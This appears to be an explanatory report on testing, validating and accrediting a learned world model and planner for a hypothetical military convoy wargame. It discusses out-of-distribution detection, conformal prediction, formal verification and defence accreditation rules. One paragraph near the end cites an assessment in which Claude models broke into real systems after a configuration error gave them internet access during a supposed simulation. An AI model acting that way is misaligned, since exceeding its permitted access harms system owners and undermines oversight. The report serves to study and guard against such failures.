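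The testers can narrow the disagreement by showing the lost games to officers who know the enemy. The officers should judge whether a real patrol could do what the trained opponent did, with the information it would have at the time. If the opponent won by using a flaw in the simulator, such as seeing through a hill, the testers should fix the flaw and retrain the opponent. If the opponent won by waiting where version 2 always halts, a real patrol could do the same after watching a few crossings.

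## Testing situations that were absent from the training data

The weather, ground and equipment can change, as can the enemy's habits. A world model returns a prediction for any input, and its prediction for a crossing unlike any in the log looks just like one for a familiar crossing. Testers need to find out how wrong the model is in such cases and whether any measurement can indicate the error in advance.

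### New values, new combinations and new things

Suppose the convoy's log contains games with visibility of 500 metres and of 1,000 metres. A crossing with visibility of 750 metres falls within that range, and the testers can run simulator games at that value. Learned models often do well in such cases, as the airflow network did at a Reynolds number between two in its training data. The exceptions are near thresholds. If the patrol's weapons reach 800 metres, the fight may change abruptly when visibility crosses that distance, so the testers should run games with visibility above and below it.

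In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) use one set of physical settings, such as gravity and friction, for training and another for evaluation. Their version of Dreamer estimates the current setting from its recent observations and actions, and scored up to 96% better than versions without that information. The convoy testers could likewise reserve some values of visibility or road condition for evaluation, though this works only for quantities they can already vary.

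A new combination is a set of familiar values that never occurred together in a logged game. Suppose a convoy scenario has 12 factors, such as visibility, load and patrol size, each with 5 levels. That gives 5¹² (about 244 million) combinations, of which 20,000 games can cover at most 0.008%. But there are only 66 pairs of factors, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,650 pairs of levels. Each game covers 66 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen set-ups can cover them all. Fifty random set-ups would miss about 13% of the pairs.

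Software testers call such a list of set-ups a *covering array*. It finds failures caused by one or two factors, but it can miss a failure that requires three, such as a heavy load, rain and a dirt road. If testers choose fifty set-ups without a given combination of three levels in mind, the chance that the set-ups include it is at most 40%. The problem is serious for world models, because the robot models that Nam and colleagues tested often became far less accurate on new combinations of familiar states and actions. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, lists combinatorial coverage among its lines of research on testing AI. One project looked for combinations in features that a network had learned, which could help when nobody can name the relevant factors.

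A test situation may include a weapon, rule or type of terrain that has no counterpart in the log. If the simulator can represent the new element, testers can add it to some games and measure the world model's error; otherwise, they have nothing to replay. The world model may also have no input for the element, in which case it predicts as though the element were absent. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a related failure in models that work from images. Such a model can reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data, and then predict movement through the wrong maze.

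### Leaving out whole families of scenarios

Testers can rehearse the arrival of something new by hiding something they already have. For the convoy, the steps would be:

1. Sort the logged games into families, such as crossings with a bridge, crossings with mines and crossings through a town.
2. Remove every game in one family and retrain the world model and the planner on the rest.
3. Test both on the missing family, with replays in the trusted simulator.
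4. Test a model trained on all the families on new games from the same family, to see how much of the error comes from unfamiliarity and how much from the family being difficult.
5. Repeat for the other families.

The result shows how models trained this way handle new situations. It does not directly test the deployed model, which is trained on every family. A situation absent from the log may also differ from it more than any family in the log differs from the others.

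*Flying on Imagination* (Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis, 2026) describes a similar test with a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The researchers trained four Dreamer-style world models, each with its own policy, in a simulated room with five upright panels. The first was trained on one fixed layout, the second on five layouts, the third on panel positions from a mathematical sequence that spreads them evenly over the room, and the fourth on independent random positions. Each policy then flew 200 times in each kind of layout and in a room with ten panels, which none had been trained on. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the target.

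| Training layouts | Same kind of layout | Worst of the four training kinds | Ten panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5 | 72.5 | 54.5 |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5 | 87.5 | 55.5 |
| Evenly spread positions | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.0 |
| Independent random positions | 88.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

The policy with the best score in its own layout had the worst in the ten-panel room. A tester who tried only familiar layouts would have chosen it. Training on five layouts instead of one helped greatly with other arrangements of five panels but hardly at all with ten. The gap between the last two rows could be luck, because the study reports only one trained policy for each row. Ten panels also leave less room to fly, so part of the drop is probably due to the task being harder.

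Zanatta and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor. Each of the four policies succeeded in all three of its flights through a corridor with five panels. In an L-shaped corridor with industrial obstacles, the policy trained on one layout failed all three times and the others never failed. In another test, the quadrotor flew for five seconds at a time using only predicted state and depth images. The predictions grew worse during each interval and recovered when sensor data returned. A convoy plan made before departure relies on 40 predicted steps with no sensor data to correct them.

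Tests of this kind have to evaluate the plans as well as the predictions. In *Flying on Imagination*, the world model with the most accurate predictions across layouts did not produce the most successful policy. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for comparing world models, found that mild changes to a scene sharply reduced planning success for most models, and that the size of the prediction error was of little use in predicting which plans would fail.

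### Disagreement among several models

Leaving out families takes a lot of retraining, so researchers have looked for ways to detect unfamiliar inputs without it. The most common is to train an *ensemble* of perhaps five networks on the same log, each from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the log has plenty of records, but nothing forces them to agree where it has few, so a wide spread in their predictions suggests an unfamiliar input. If the five networks predict that the patrol is 410, 420, 430, 440 and 450 metres away, the standard deviation of their predictions is about 14 metres.

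Disagreement among an ensemble's networks often ranks errors well but misstates their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, the study of a walking robot's world model, found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of the true values fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, instead of the expected 68% or so. At every step, the released program fed all five networks the average of their predictions, so their separate errors never built up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. The networks also share most of their layers, which limits how far they can disagree.

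Outside the training data, disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five models of a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with error when a trained policy chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. A planner that tries unusual orders may therefore take the model into conditions where disagreement no longer indicates error.

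In Dreamer-type models, disagreement between the networks can fall even when the predictions are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, started rollouts from unusual states and found that the predictions tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The networks then agreed again, although the real robot would have been in a different state. When the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward. In models that predict measured quantities, such as joint angles, error and disagreement grew together. A wargame model that predicts unit positions directly may behave more like these models, but the testers would have to check.

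An ensemble gives no warning when the inputs look familiar but the rules behind them have changed. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Similarly, if the patrol gets a sensor with twice the range and the state doesn't include that change, all five convoy networks will still predict the old detection rate with high confidence.

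### Distance from the training data

Testers can also measure directly how far a situation lies from the log by representing each state and order as a list of numbers and computing its distance from the logged examples. They then set a threshold that, say, 95% of held-out familiar cases fall below, and flag anything above it.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how the numbers vary together. Suppose heavy convoys in the log nearly always drive slowly, so that load and speed have a correlation of −0.9. A convoy one standard deviation heavier than average and one standard deviation faster has two ordinary values. With ρ for the correlation, and x and y for the two values in standard deviations from the mean, its distance is

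√[(x² + y² − 2ρxy) / (1 − ρ²)] = √(3.8 / 0.19) = 4.5.

A convoy that is equally heavy but one standard deviation slower scores 1.0. The measure therefore detects an unusual combination that checking each number separately would miss.

A situation's numerical distance from the training data may have little to do with its danger. A route one metre to the left may be nearly identical in every number but cross a mine. Adding irrelevant numbers, such as the colour of the trucks, can also hide differences in the important ones. In Vakalis's tests on two other types of world model, distance alone had rank correlations with error of 0.52 and 0.14, compared with 0.78 and 0.42 for disagreement. A score that weighted the two equally had done slightly better than disagreement alone on the models used to develop it, but did slightly worse on both of the other types. The convoy testers should not assume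 that a warning score tuned on one world model will work on the next version.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. A detector learns only from familiar examples, because nobody can show it the unfamiliar ones in advance. If a new situation can produce the same input as an old one, no detector can always tell them apart. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proved that detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, if the detector comes from a limited class of functions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that it can be impossible even without that restriction. However many familiar examples the detector has, infinitely many possible worlds fit them, and a given new point is familiar in some of those worlds and unfamiliar in others.

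Extra assumptions make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, the detector can accept anything within τ of a logged record and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the log grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection can work if the data vary smoothly enough. For the convoy, nobody knows τ, and a hidden jammer or a longer-range sensor can reduce τ to zero.

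### Models that estimate their own error

Some recent systems use a single model to compute a warning that its predictions may be wrong. Hansen and Wang trained a video world model on 200 simulated control tasks and tested three such signals. The first measures how much a prediction changes when it is turned into an image and back. The second measures how much the prediction changes during the last stages of computation. The third measures the spread of predictions when the computation is repeated with different random numbers. On 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the model's prediction error.

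That result covers new games of familiar kinds. On 10 tasks that the model had never seen, it predicted much worse than repeating the last image would. A planner using a version with more balanced training still scored 0.28 on these tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. The researchers then used the first signal to choose what to record next, and retrained the model on 50 new runs from each unseen task and from each of 10 familiar ones. The retrained model predicted better than repeating the last image would, and the planner's score rose to 0.33. Data from human players or expert policies raised it to 0.36.

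In *Imagining Before Acting*, a thesis on robot manipulation, Pan (2026) trained a system to predict the error of a robot's world model from the model's internal activity. The robot did its full planning only on steps where the predicted error was high. It performed as well as when it did full planning on every step, with about half as much planning.

These systems use the signal to decide where to spend effort, and the convoy testers could do the same. They could replay the planner's proposals in order of predicted error, highest first, and add those games to the log. A mistake in the ranking would then waste some simulator time, whereas if they used the signal to skip replaying some plans, a mistake could leave a bad plan undetected.

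Other methods need evidence from the new situation. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) compares a world model's predictions with what then happened and estimates how the effect of the actions has changed, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. This can reveal a hidden change that an ensemble misses, but only after the convoy has started moving, so it belongs with methods that give warnings during use.

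### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to calculate a limit on its next error, without assuming anything about how the model works. For example, the convoy testers could use it to calculate a limit on the error in the patrol's predicted position.

1. They freeze the world model and play 99 new simulator games.
2. For each game, they record the largest position error at any step.
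3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the 95th smallest, say 420 metres, as the limit.

For a new game drawn in the same way, there is at least a 95% chance that the error will be 420 metres or less. The new game brings the total to 100, and its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In general, for n calibration games and an accepted failure rate α, the limit is the calibration error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration games. For any one set of 99, the true probability is usually between about 90% and 98%.

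The argument requires the new game to be *exchangeable* with the other 99, meaning that their order makes no difference. A planner that seeks out new states breaks this condition. If the calibration games follow the old logging policy, about one in a thousand uses the riverbed, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 99 does. The planner might send most convoys there. The limit of 420 metres could then be useless for the planner's games, though it would still be correct for the old ones.

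*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the plan also changes the behaviour that the model has to predict. For example, pedestrians walk differently when a car drives differently. The paper's method therefore changes the plan in small stages. Each stage involves measuring the errors again and widening the limit by the most that the next change could alter the other side's path. If a change of 1 km/h in the convoy's speed could move the patrol by at most 20 metres, a plan that differs by up to 5 km/h would need a limit of 420 + 100 = 520 metres. This calculation assumes that the other side reacts in proportion to the change. The assumption fails for a patrol that attacks as soon as it sees the convoy, because a tiny change in speed may decide whether it sees the convoy at all.

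Statisticians can also give more weight to calibration games that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights depend on how likely each situation is before and after the change, which is hard to estimate when a situation has many variables. In the riverbed case, the calibration set would probably have no similar game to weight. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that a safety guarantee calibrated on the training distribution may not hold on a different one.

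An adaptive version makes no assumption about the source of the data. It widens the limit after each miss and narrows it after each success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target. Cao and Bansal used it to make a robot more cautious as its world model's errors grew, and it avoided the crash in the slippery zone. But the long run can be very long. With their settings, a target of 20% misses and a step size of 0.05, the guarantee for a 40-step crossing is that misses will differ from the target by at most

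(0.8 + 0.05) / (40 × 0.05) = 0.425.

The limit could therefore fail on as many as 62% of the steps without contradicting the theorem.

The convoy testers can use the basic method safely if they calibrate it on the frozen planner's own proposals, with starting positions drawn the same way as they will be in use. They have to repeat the calibration whenever the developers retrain the planner or the world model. A new weapon would still invalidate the limit.

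### Searching for failures

Random test games seldom find rare failures. An automated search instead uses the results so far to choose the next game. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, tried this on a world model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. They listed 12,016 valid starting conditions and allowed the search to test 64. After a few initial tests, the program fitted a statistical model of where errors were large. Each later test used either a condition that this model rated as promising or a known bad case with one factor changed.

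The new search method found an error above the researchers' threshold in 54.7% of its runs, compared with 10.9% for random testing. A standard search method without the one-factor changes found one in 40.6% of runs, but the difference between the two search methods could be due to chance. The random testing result suggests that only about 1 condition in 550 produced an error above the threshold.

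Shi and colleagues used new random numbers to retest the high-error conditions they had found, to guard against the selection effect that also inflates a planner's best scores. In a separate experiment, they tested conditions one step away. Errors were high there too, which suggests that failures cluster in small regions. The researchers stress that the search does not estimate how often failures would occur in use. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that there are no failures, because it tries only the factors on its list.

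For the convoy, the testers would search for starting positions where a plan's imagined value most exceeds its replayed value. With 64 positions and 20 replays of each, the search takes nine days on one machine or about two hours on a hundred. They need the trusted simulator for this, because a search run entirely inside the convoy's world model could report ambushes that would not happen and miss ones that would. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven robot world models with simulators and real robots, and found that a model could match how often a policy succeeds without reproducing how it fails. In one case the robot failed while placing an object, but the model predicted a failure while carrying it.

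### Rules that must always hold

Testers can recognise some errors without any replay. A destroyed unit cannot fire, a truck's fuel cannot rise unless something refuels it, and a convoy cannot travel faster than its top speed. Testers can write such rules as short programs and run them on every imagined game. Generating a million games takes 28 hours, and the checks add little to that time. Hansen and Wang describe a model of the video game Pong in which the ball jumps back into play after a point. A rule limiting how far the ball can move in one step would catch that error.

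These checks also work on situations that nobody can replay, including new combinations and values outside the logged range. If a check fails mostly when the convoy is in the riverbed, that suggests the log has little data on that situation. Testers can also add rules that compare pairs of games. For example, giving the patrol a weaker sensor and changing nothing else should not make detection more likely in the next step.

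An imagined game can obey every rule and still predict the wrong winner. No physical law fixes the chance of an ambush, so rule checks leave the most important numbers, such as this one, untested. Testers also need to write the rules carefully, because a destroyed truck may still explode and damage its neighbours. Developers may make the program correct forbidden predictions, for instance by cancelling any shot from a destroyed unit. The corrected model then passes every check, but the cause of the bad prediction may remain and affect other quantities. Testers should therefore ask how many violations occurred before correction.

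### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the testers replay 300 crossings and the planner never orders the convoy over a bridge too weak for its trucks. If the true rate of such orders were p, the chance of seeing none in n games would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give at least a 5% chance solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 games without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 games without a failure, which is 500 hours of simulator time, or five hours on a hundred machines. A single failure in 300 games would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Three successful flights, as in the L-shaped corridor, would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

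The games have to be independent. If the 3,000 games come from 50 starting set-ups with 60 games each, and the weak bridge matters in only some set-ups, the testers have tried only 50 independent cases. The upper limit on the share of set-ups with the problem is then about 6%.

The result also applies only to scenarios drawn the same way as the ones tested. If 5% of real crossings involve a new type of mine missing from the simulator, and the planner fails in all of them, its real failure rate is at least 5%, however many simulator games it completes without failing. More games reduce uncertainty only about the kinds of crossings the simulator includes.

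### What a proof about a learned model covers

*Formal verification* uses a proof instead of samples. It can show that the model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region, including inputs that appear in no log. One common method is *reachability analysis*, which tracks a whole set of states forward in time instead of a single state.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a very simple learned model predicts the distance between convoy and patrol, in kilometres, as

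next distance = 0.9 × current distance + 0.3 × u,

where u is between 0 and 1 and depends on the convoy's speed. The distance starts somewhere between 4 and 5, and the testers want to prove that it stays above 2. The smallest possible next distance is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the largest is 0.9 × 5 + 0.3 = 4.8. Repeating the calculation gives 3.24 to 4.62, and so on. After six steps the smallest distance is 2.13, and after seven it is 1.91. The proof therefore covers six steps, for every starting distance in the range and every choice of speed.

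This proof applies only to the model. To extend it to the trusted simulator, the testers need a limit on the model's error. If each prediction may be wrong by up to 0.1 kilometres, the smallest distance falls to 3.5, 3.05, 2.65, 2.28 and then 1.95, so the proof covers only four steps. The 0.1 limit has to hold in every situation the proof includes, and samples from the simulator cannot establish that with certainty. In real networks, the calculated ranges also tend to grow wider than the true ones at every layer. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two x's in x − x as separate quantities gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

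Several robot safety systems use reachability analysis to work out the states from which a crash is unavoidable, with a learned world model in place of known equations. Cao and Bansal describe a car with one such system that crashed in a slippery zone. The system's steering calculations were reasonable for the learned model, but the model did not match the environment.

The most ambitious plan to use proofs of this kind is *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, which need not be learned, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification or the probability of a violation is below some limit. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI that produced it.

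Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, because the proofs would rest on rough approximations of it and on incomplete measurements. Combat is a particularly hard case because the standard attrition laws did not fit the records from Kursk well, and no one has a tested equation for predicting how a frightened patrol will act.

AI systems now prove hard mathematical theorems in a form that a computer can check, so proving may soon be the easier half of the work. It still will not be trivial, because a theorem about a large network can require an enormous number of separate cases, and skill at finding elegant proofs may not help much with those. For the convoy, the larger obstacle is the missing premises about the enemy, which a better prover cannot supply.

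The testers could avoid predicting the patrol by assuming only that it cannot drive faster than 60 km/h. A proof from that premise would cover any tactics within the limit, including ones nobody has thought of. But during a 95-minute crossing, a patrol could come from 95 kilometres away, so almost no route would pass. Proofs are more promising for narrow claims with reliable premises, such as the claim that no order the planner can give will put a loaded truck on a bridge whose recorded limit is below the truck's weight.

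## Deciding whether to accept the system, for what, and when to test again

Version 2 of the convoy planner does slightly better than the staff plan against the scripted patrol, but much worse against an opponent trained to beat the planner. Someone has to decide whether the staff may use it, and for what. US defence rules call this decision *accreditation*, the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

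### Who decides under US rules

DoD Instruction 5000.61 separates judging a model's accuracy from deciding whether to use it. A *validation authority* determines how accurately the model represents the real world for the intended use. An *accreditation authority* then approves or refuses that use. Each military service must ensure that the models it uses are accredited, so the decision does not belong to the developers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over how models represent foreign forces, and each service has final authority over how widely shared models represent its own forces.

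This division suits a hand-built simulator, where the convoy and the patrol have separate code. In the convoy's world model, one network predicts both, so the intelligence agency would have a separate enemy model to examine only if the developers had also logged the enemy's orders.

The instruction also requires a record that identifies, at a minimum, the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the data and their sources, the tests and results, the known limitations and risks, and who made the decision.

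Two manuals from December 2024 add rules for operational testing, in which a test agency tries a system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies when simulation results replace required live data. The test agency accredits the simulation against criteria it sets at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Where live data don't exist, testers may use other evidence, such as expert review or a more detailed model, but the manual warns that the lack of data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. If the convoy testers reported replays instead of live crossings as official results, their trusted simulator would need this accreditation.

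The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems but excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This excludes the convoy planner because of how it learned. Instruction 5000.61 covers the world model, which represents the crossing, but arguably not the planner, which only chooses orders. If the department bought the planner, the general rules in its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) would still apply. Testers can also voluntarily borrow from the AI manual, which calls for test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, and for a way to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

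These documents appear to still be in force in December 2026, though how much they matter in practice is less certain. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, used its January AI strategy to tell its chief AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy. The department also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Some requirements for operational testing are set by statute, but many of the detailed procedures probably are not.

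According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the 2026 defence authorisation act directs a new team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* gives 2028 as the deadline for assessing major systems.

### British and Chinese rules

Britain's main policy for military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It covers the ministry's development and use of AI generally, whether or not the AI counts as a simulation. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists the directive's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The directive also sets requirements for the stages of an AI system's life. According to *Principles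 into Practice*, a guide produced with the UK's defence science laboratory, these stages run from development through monitoring and incident reporting to decommissioning. The law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers that the ministry's guidance calls for evidence about the whole system as well as performance figures for the model. For the convoy, that would mean evidence about the combination of the planner, the world model and the staff who use them.

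China has a standard specifically for AI in wargames, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC)'s *智能兵棋推演系统设计要求* (design requirements for intelligent wargame systems, 2025). It covers system architecture, the interfaces through which AI agents join a game, distributed training and service procedures. It defines an intelligent wargame system partly by its ability to train learning agents and generate game data quickly. Its stated scope does not include checking the game against real combat, although it refers to a separate standard for algorithms and models. A wargame could meet the interface requirements and still predict battles badly.

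### The Navy's risk-based method

None of these rules fixes how much evidence is enough. Hall and Turner (2025), in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, describe how the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division decides. Its method starts from what would happen if the model gave a wrong answer. If someone might die, the model needs a lot of evidence. If users would soon notice and correct the mistake, it needs less. The method has eight steps:

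1. Write a detailed statement of the intended use.
2. Work out what the model must be able to do, how accurate it must be, and what users need in order to avoid misusing it.
3. Set acceptance criteria and decide how to measure them.
4. Assess the risk of using the model, given the evidence that already exists.
5. Identify the missing evidence that matters and plan how to get it.
6. Carry out the plan and write up the results.
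7. Assess the risk again.
8. Decide, and record the decision in an accreditation report.

If the remaining risk is low, the assessors recommend full accreditation. Otherwise they can recommend accreditation with limitations, accreditation after the developers modify the model, or no accreditation. Gaps with a low-risk workaround need no further testing, which keeps the cost down. In the convoy example, a bad plan could kill the crews if it replaced the staff plan, but would mostly waste time if officers only considered it alongside their own.

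Hall and Turner's main example uses real missile test results, recast as a training simulator. The simulated and real missiles flew very different paths. Both missed, and the simulated miss distance was half the measured one. This showed that something was wrong but not what, so the assessors compared the autopilot and other parts separately. They found that the real missile's accelerometers had recorded implausibly erratic noise between two and five seconds into the flight, so the simulation was more credible than the test data for that period. Hall and Turner recommend that modellers help plan live tests, because the tests may otherwise not record the data needed for a comparison.

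Their other lessons are about expert reviews. Reviewers should judge the model against the agreed criteria, because otherwise they tend to discuss how they would have built it. Panels work better with fewer than eight or ten active members.

According to Hall and Turner, the method works regardless of the availability and quality of validation data. It works in the sense that it always leads to a decision, but when data are scarce, that decision rests mostly on expert judgment and on comparisons with other models, which may share the same faults. Hall and Turner work for a contractor that does these assessments for the Navy, and they do not compare the method's results with any alternative's.

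### What changes when the model is retrained often

Instruction 5000.61 requires validation throughout a model's life and a record of the version, but it does not specify how large a change requires a new decision on whether to accept the model. An engineer who corrects a truck's top speed in a hand-built simulator can usually list what else the correction affects, whereas retraining a neural network can change every prediction it makes. The AI manual goes further than the instruction by requiring a plan for when models will be retrained and which tests will follow, but each programme chooses its own triggers.

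Verification also covers less of a learned model. The instruction defines verification as checking that a model matches its developer's conceptual description. Testers can check the convoy model's training code and data this way, but they can't check how the network calculates the chance of an ambush, because no document describes how it should.

Frequent retraining also uses up test data. The manual on simulations requires developers to improve a model with new live data, and forbids validating a model with data used to create, fit or train it. Each live run can therefore serve as a test only once, before developers use its data to improve the model.

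More versions also mean more chances to pass by luck. An equivalence test passes a version whose true error is exactly at the tolerance about 5% of the time. If the developers submit 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

The testers should therefore keep a record of every version submitted, including the failures, and demand stronger results as the number grows.

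Automation can handle much of the extra work. *Advancing Model Credibility for Linked Multi-Physics Surrogate Models*, by Schunk, McMurray and Gonzales, describes a process at Sandia National Laboratories for checking fast substitutes for slower engineering models. A script prints a model's inputs and tests how its results change with its settings. Engineers add the assumptions and known uncertainties, and compiling the whole file takes under two or three hours. In one sample, a time step of 0.1 seconds produced an error of about 10³⁶. Shortening the step to 0.01 seconds reduced the error to about 0.01 and barely changed the running time. Schunk and colleagues intend the process for early design work, not as a replacement for full validation.

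For the convoy, replaying version 2 and the staff plan from 1,000 positions takes just over three hours on a hundred machines. Training five new opponents takes about a week. The testers could repeat both for a planner that changes every month, but not for one that changes every day.

### An assurance case for version 2

An *assurance case* sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it, the evidence and the known gaps. It shows which conclusion depends on which test, so a failure on one test remains visible even if the system scores well on another.

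Under the original claim, the invented convoy planner's plan may replace the staff plan whenever its imagined advantage is at least 0.10. The argument is that this would be safe if all the supporting claims in the table were true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The world model values version 2's plans accurately enough | Average gap of 0.03 over 1,000 replays, and a 90% interval within the tolerance of 0.05 | The average may hide bad starting positions |
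| The plans beat the staff plan by enough to justify a change | 0.87 against 0.84 | The lead is far below 0.10, and too few replays cover the cases where the staff would switch |
| The plans survive an enemy that adapts | 0.52 against a trained opponent, while the staff plan keeps 0.66 against its own | The claim fails, and a better opponent could do more damage |
| The simulator represents a real crossing well enough | Transit times and 9 arrivals in 12 exercise runs | The true arrival rate could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, and little evidence covers what a patrol does after a sighting |
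| Staff will recognise crossings outside the tested range | Written limits and a warning score for unfamiliar inputs | A hidden change, such as a new enemy sensor, may give no warning |

The original claim fails because the third claim is false and the second lacks support. Version 2 is still slightly better against an enemy that has not adapted, but the staff asked for an improvement of 0.10 because they did not want to change plans for a small and uncertain gain. The test against the trained opponent shows that the change could also leave them 0.14 worse off.

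A narrower claim is easier to support. If staff replay and review every proposal, a bad one should mostly waste their time. The accreditation authority could write:

Staff may use version 2 to propose plans for one supply convoy crossing the mapped area by day, but they must write their own plan first. They must replay each proposal 100 times against the scripted patrol and 100 times against the trained opponent, and an officer who knows the ground must review it. No proposal may replace the staff plan, but staff may borrow an idea from one if they replay their changed plan in the same way. This acceptance covers only the recorded versions of the planner, world model and simulator, and ends after 12 months.

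Staff write their own plan first because people tend to defer to a machine's advice. Replaying a proposal 200 times takes about a day and a half on one computer, or 20 minutes on a hundred, so staff will need more than the one hour and one computer specified in the intended-use statement.

### Limits and an alarm during use

The software should refuse any request outside the accepted uses, such as a night crossing. If a crossing is allowed but unlike the logged games, the software should show a warning and the staff should rely on their own plan. The lack of a warning is not evidence that a proposal is safe.

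The planner should also have no connection to live systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Those models were general-purpose agents carrying out cyberattacks, whereas the convoy planner can only produce a plan. But if the planner sent orders through the same interface in games and in operations, one wrong setting could send a simulated order to a real convoy. The planner should therefore run on a separate machine, and an officer should copy any idea worth using into the staff plan by hand.

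Staff can also use their replays as an alarm. The testers accepted an average gap of 0.03 between imagined and replayed values. Suppose staff stop using the planner if the gap reaches 0.10 over 100 replays against the scripted patrol. For a plan with an imagined value of 0.90, about 87 of the 100 convoys should arrive, and staff would stop using the planner if 80 or fewer did.

| True gap | Chance that the alarm goes off |
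|---|---|
| 0.03 (as accepted) | 3% |
| 0.06 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 54% |
| 0.15 | 90% |

Over 20 crossings, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 50%, and higher in practice because some starting positions have a larger gap than the average. A false alarm does little harm, since the convoy already follows the staff plan. The testers can then run 400 new replays in 40 minutes on a hundred machines, and keep the planner out of use if the measured gap is still above 0.07. The planner would fail this second test about 1% of the time if the true gap were 0.03, and about 93% if it were 0.10.

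The alarm often misses a small lasting change, such as a gap that has doubled to 0.06, so the testers should also keep a running average over many crossings. Neither check can detect errors that the world model and the simulator share. To find those, staff have to compare real transit times and sightings with the simulator's predictions after each crossing.

### Changes that end the acceptance

Some changes should end the acceptance even if no alarm has gone off. Under DOT&E's older guidance, each new use requires a new accreditation, but the work can usually focus on what has changed. The same approach suits other changes to the convoy planner.

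| Change | What the testers need to do |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the world model or the planner | Repeat the prediction tests, replays and opponent training |
| The planner searches for longer, or runs on a compressed network | Repeat the replays from new positions and train new opponents |
| The simulator changes | Replay both plans again, and check whether the world model still matches the simulator |
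| Either side gets new equipment or changes its tactics | Update the simulator first, then test everything that depends on it |
| The enemy obtains a copy of the planner | Stop using it until developers have a new version that withstands newly trained opponents |
| Staff want to use it at night or for several convoys | Write a new intended-use statement and start again |

Replacing a broken screen changes nothing that the tests measured, so it needs no new decision. Moving the network to different hardware might require one, because small numerical differences can change which plan scores highest. The testers can check by running the same 1,000 positions on both machines and comparing the plans.

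### Speed and evidence

The Pentagon's January strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. It argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and sets a target of having the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. The argument for speed also applies to a planner like the convoy's, though the 30-day target does not apply directly. An enemy keeps adapting during a long test, and the staff get no benefit from the planner until the test ends.

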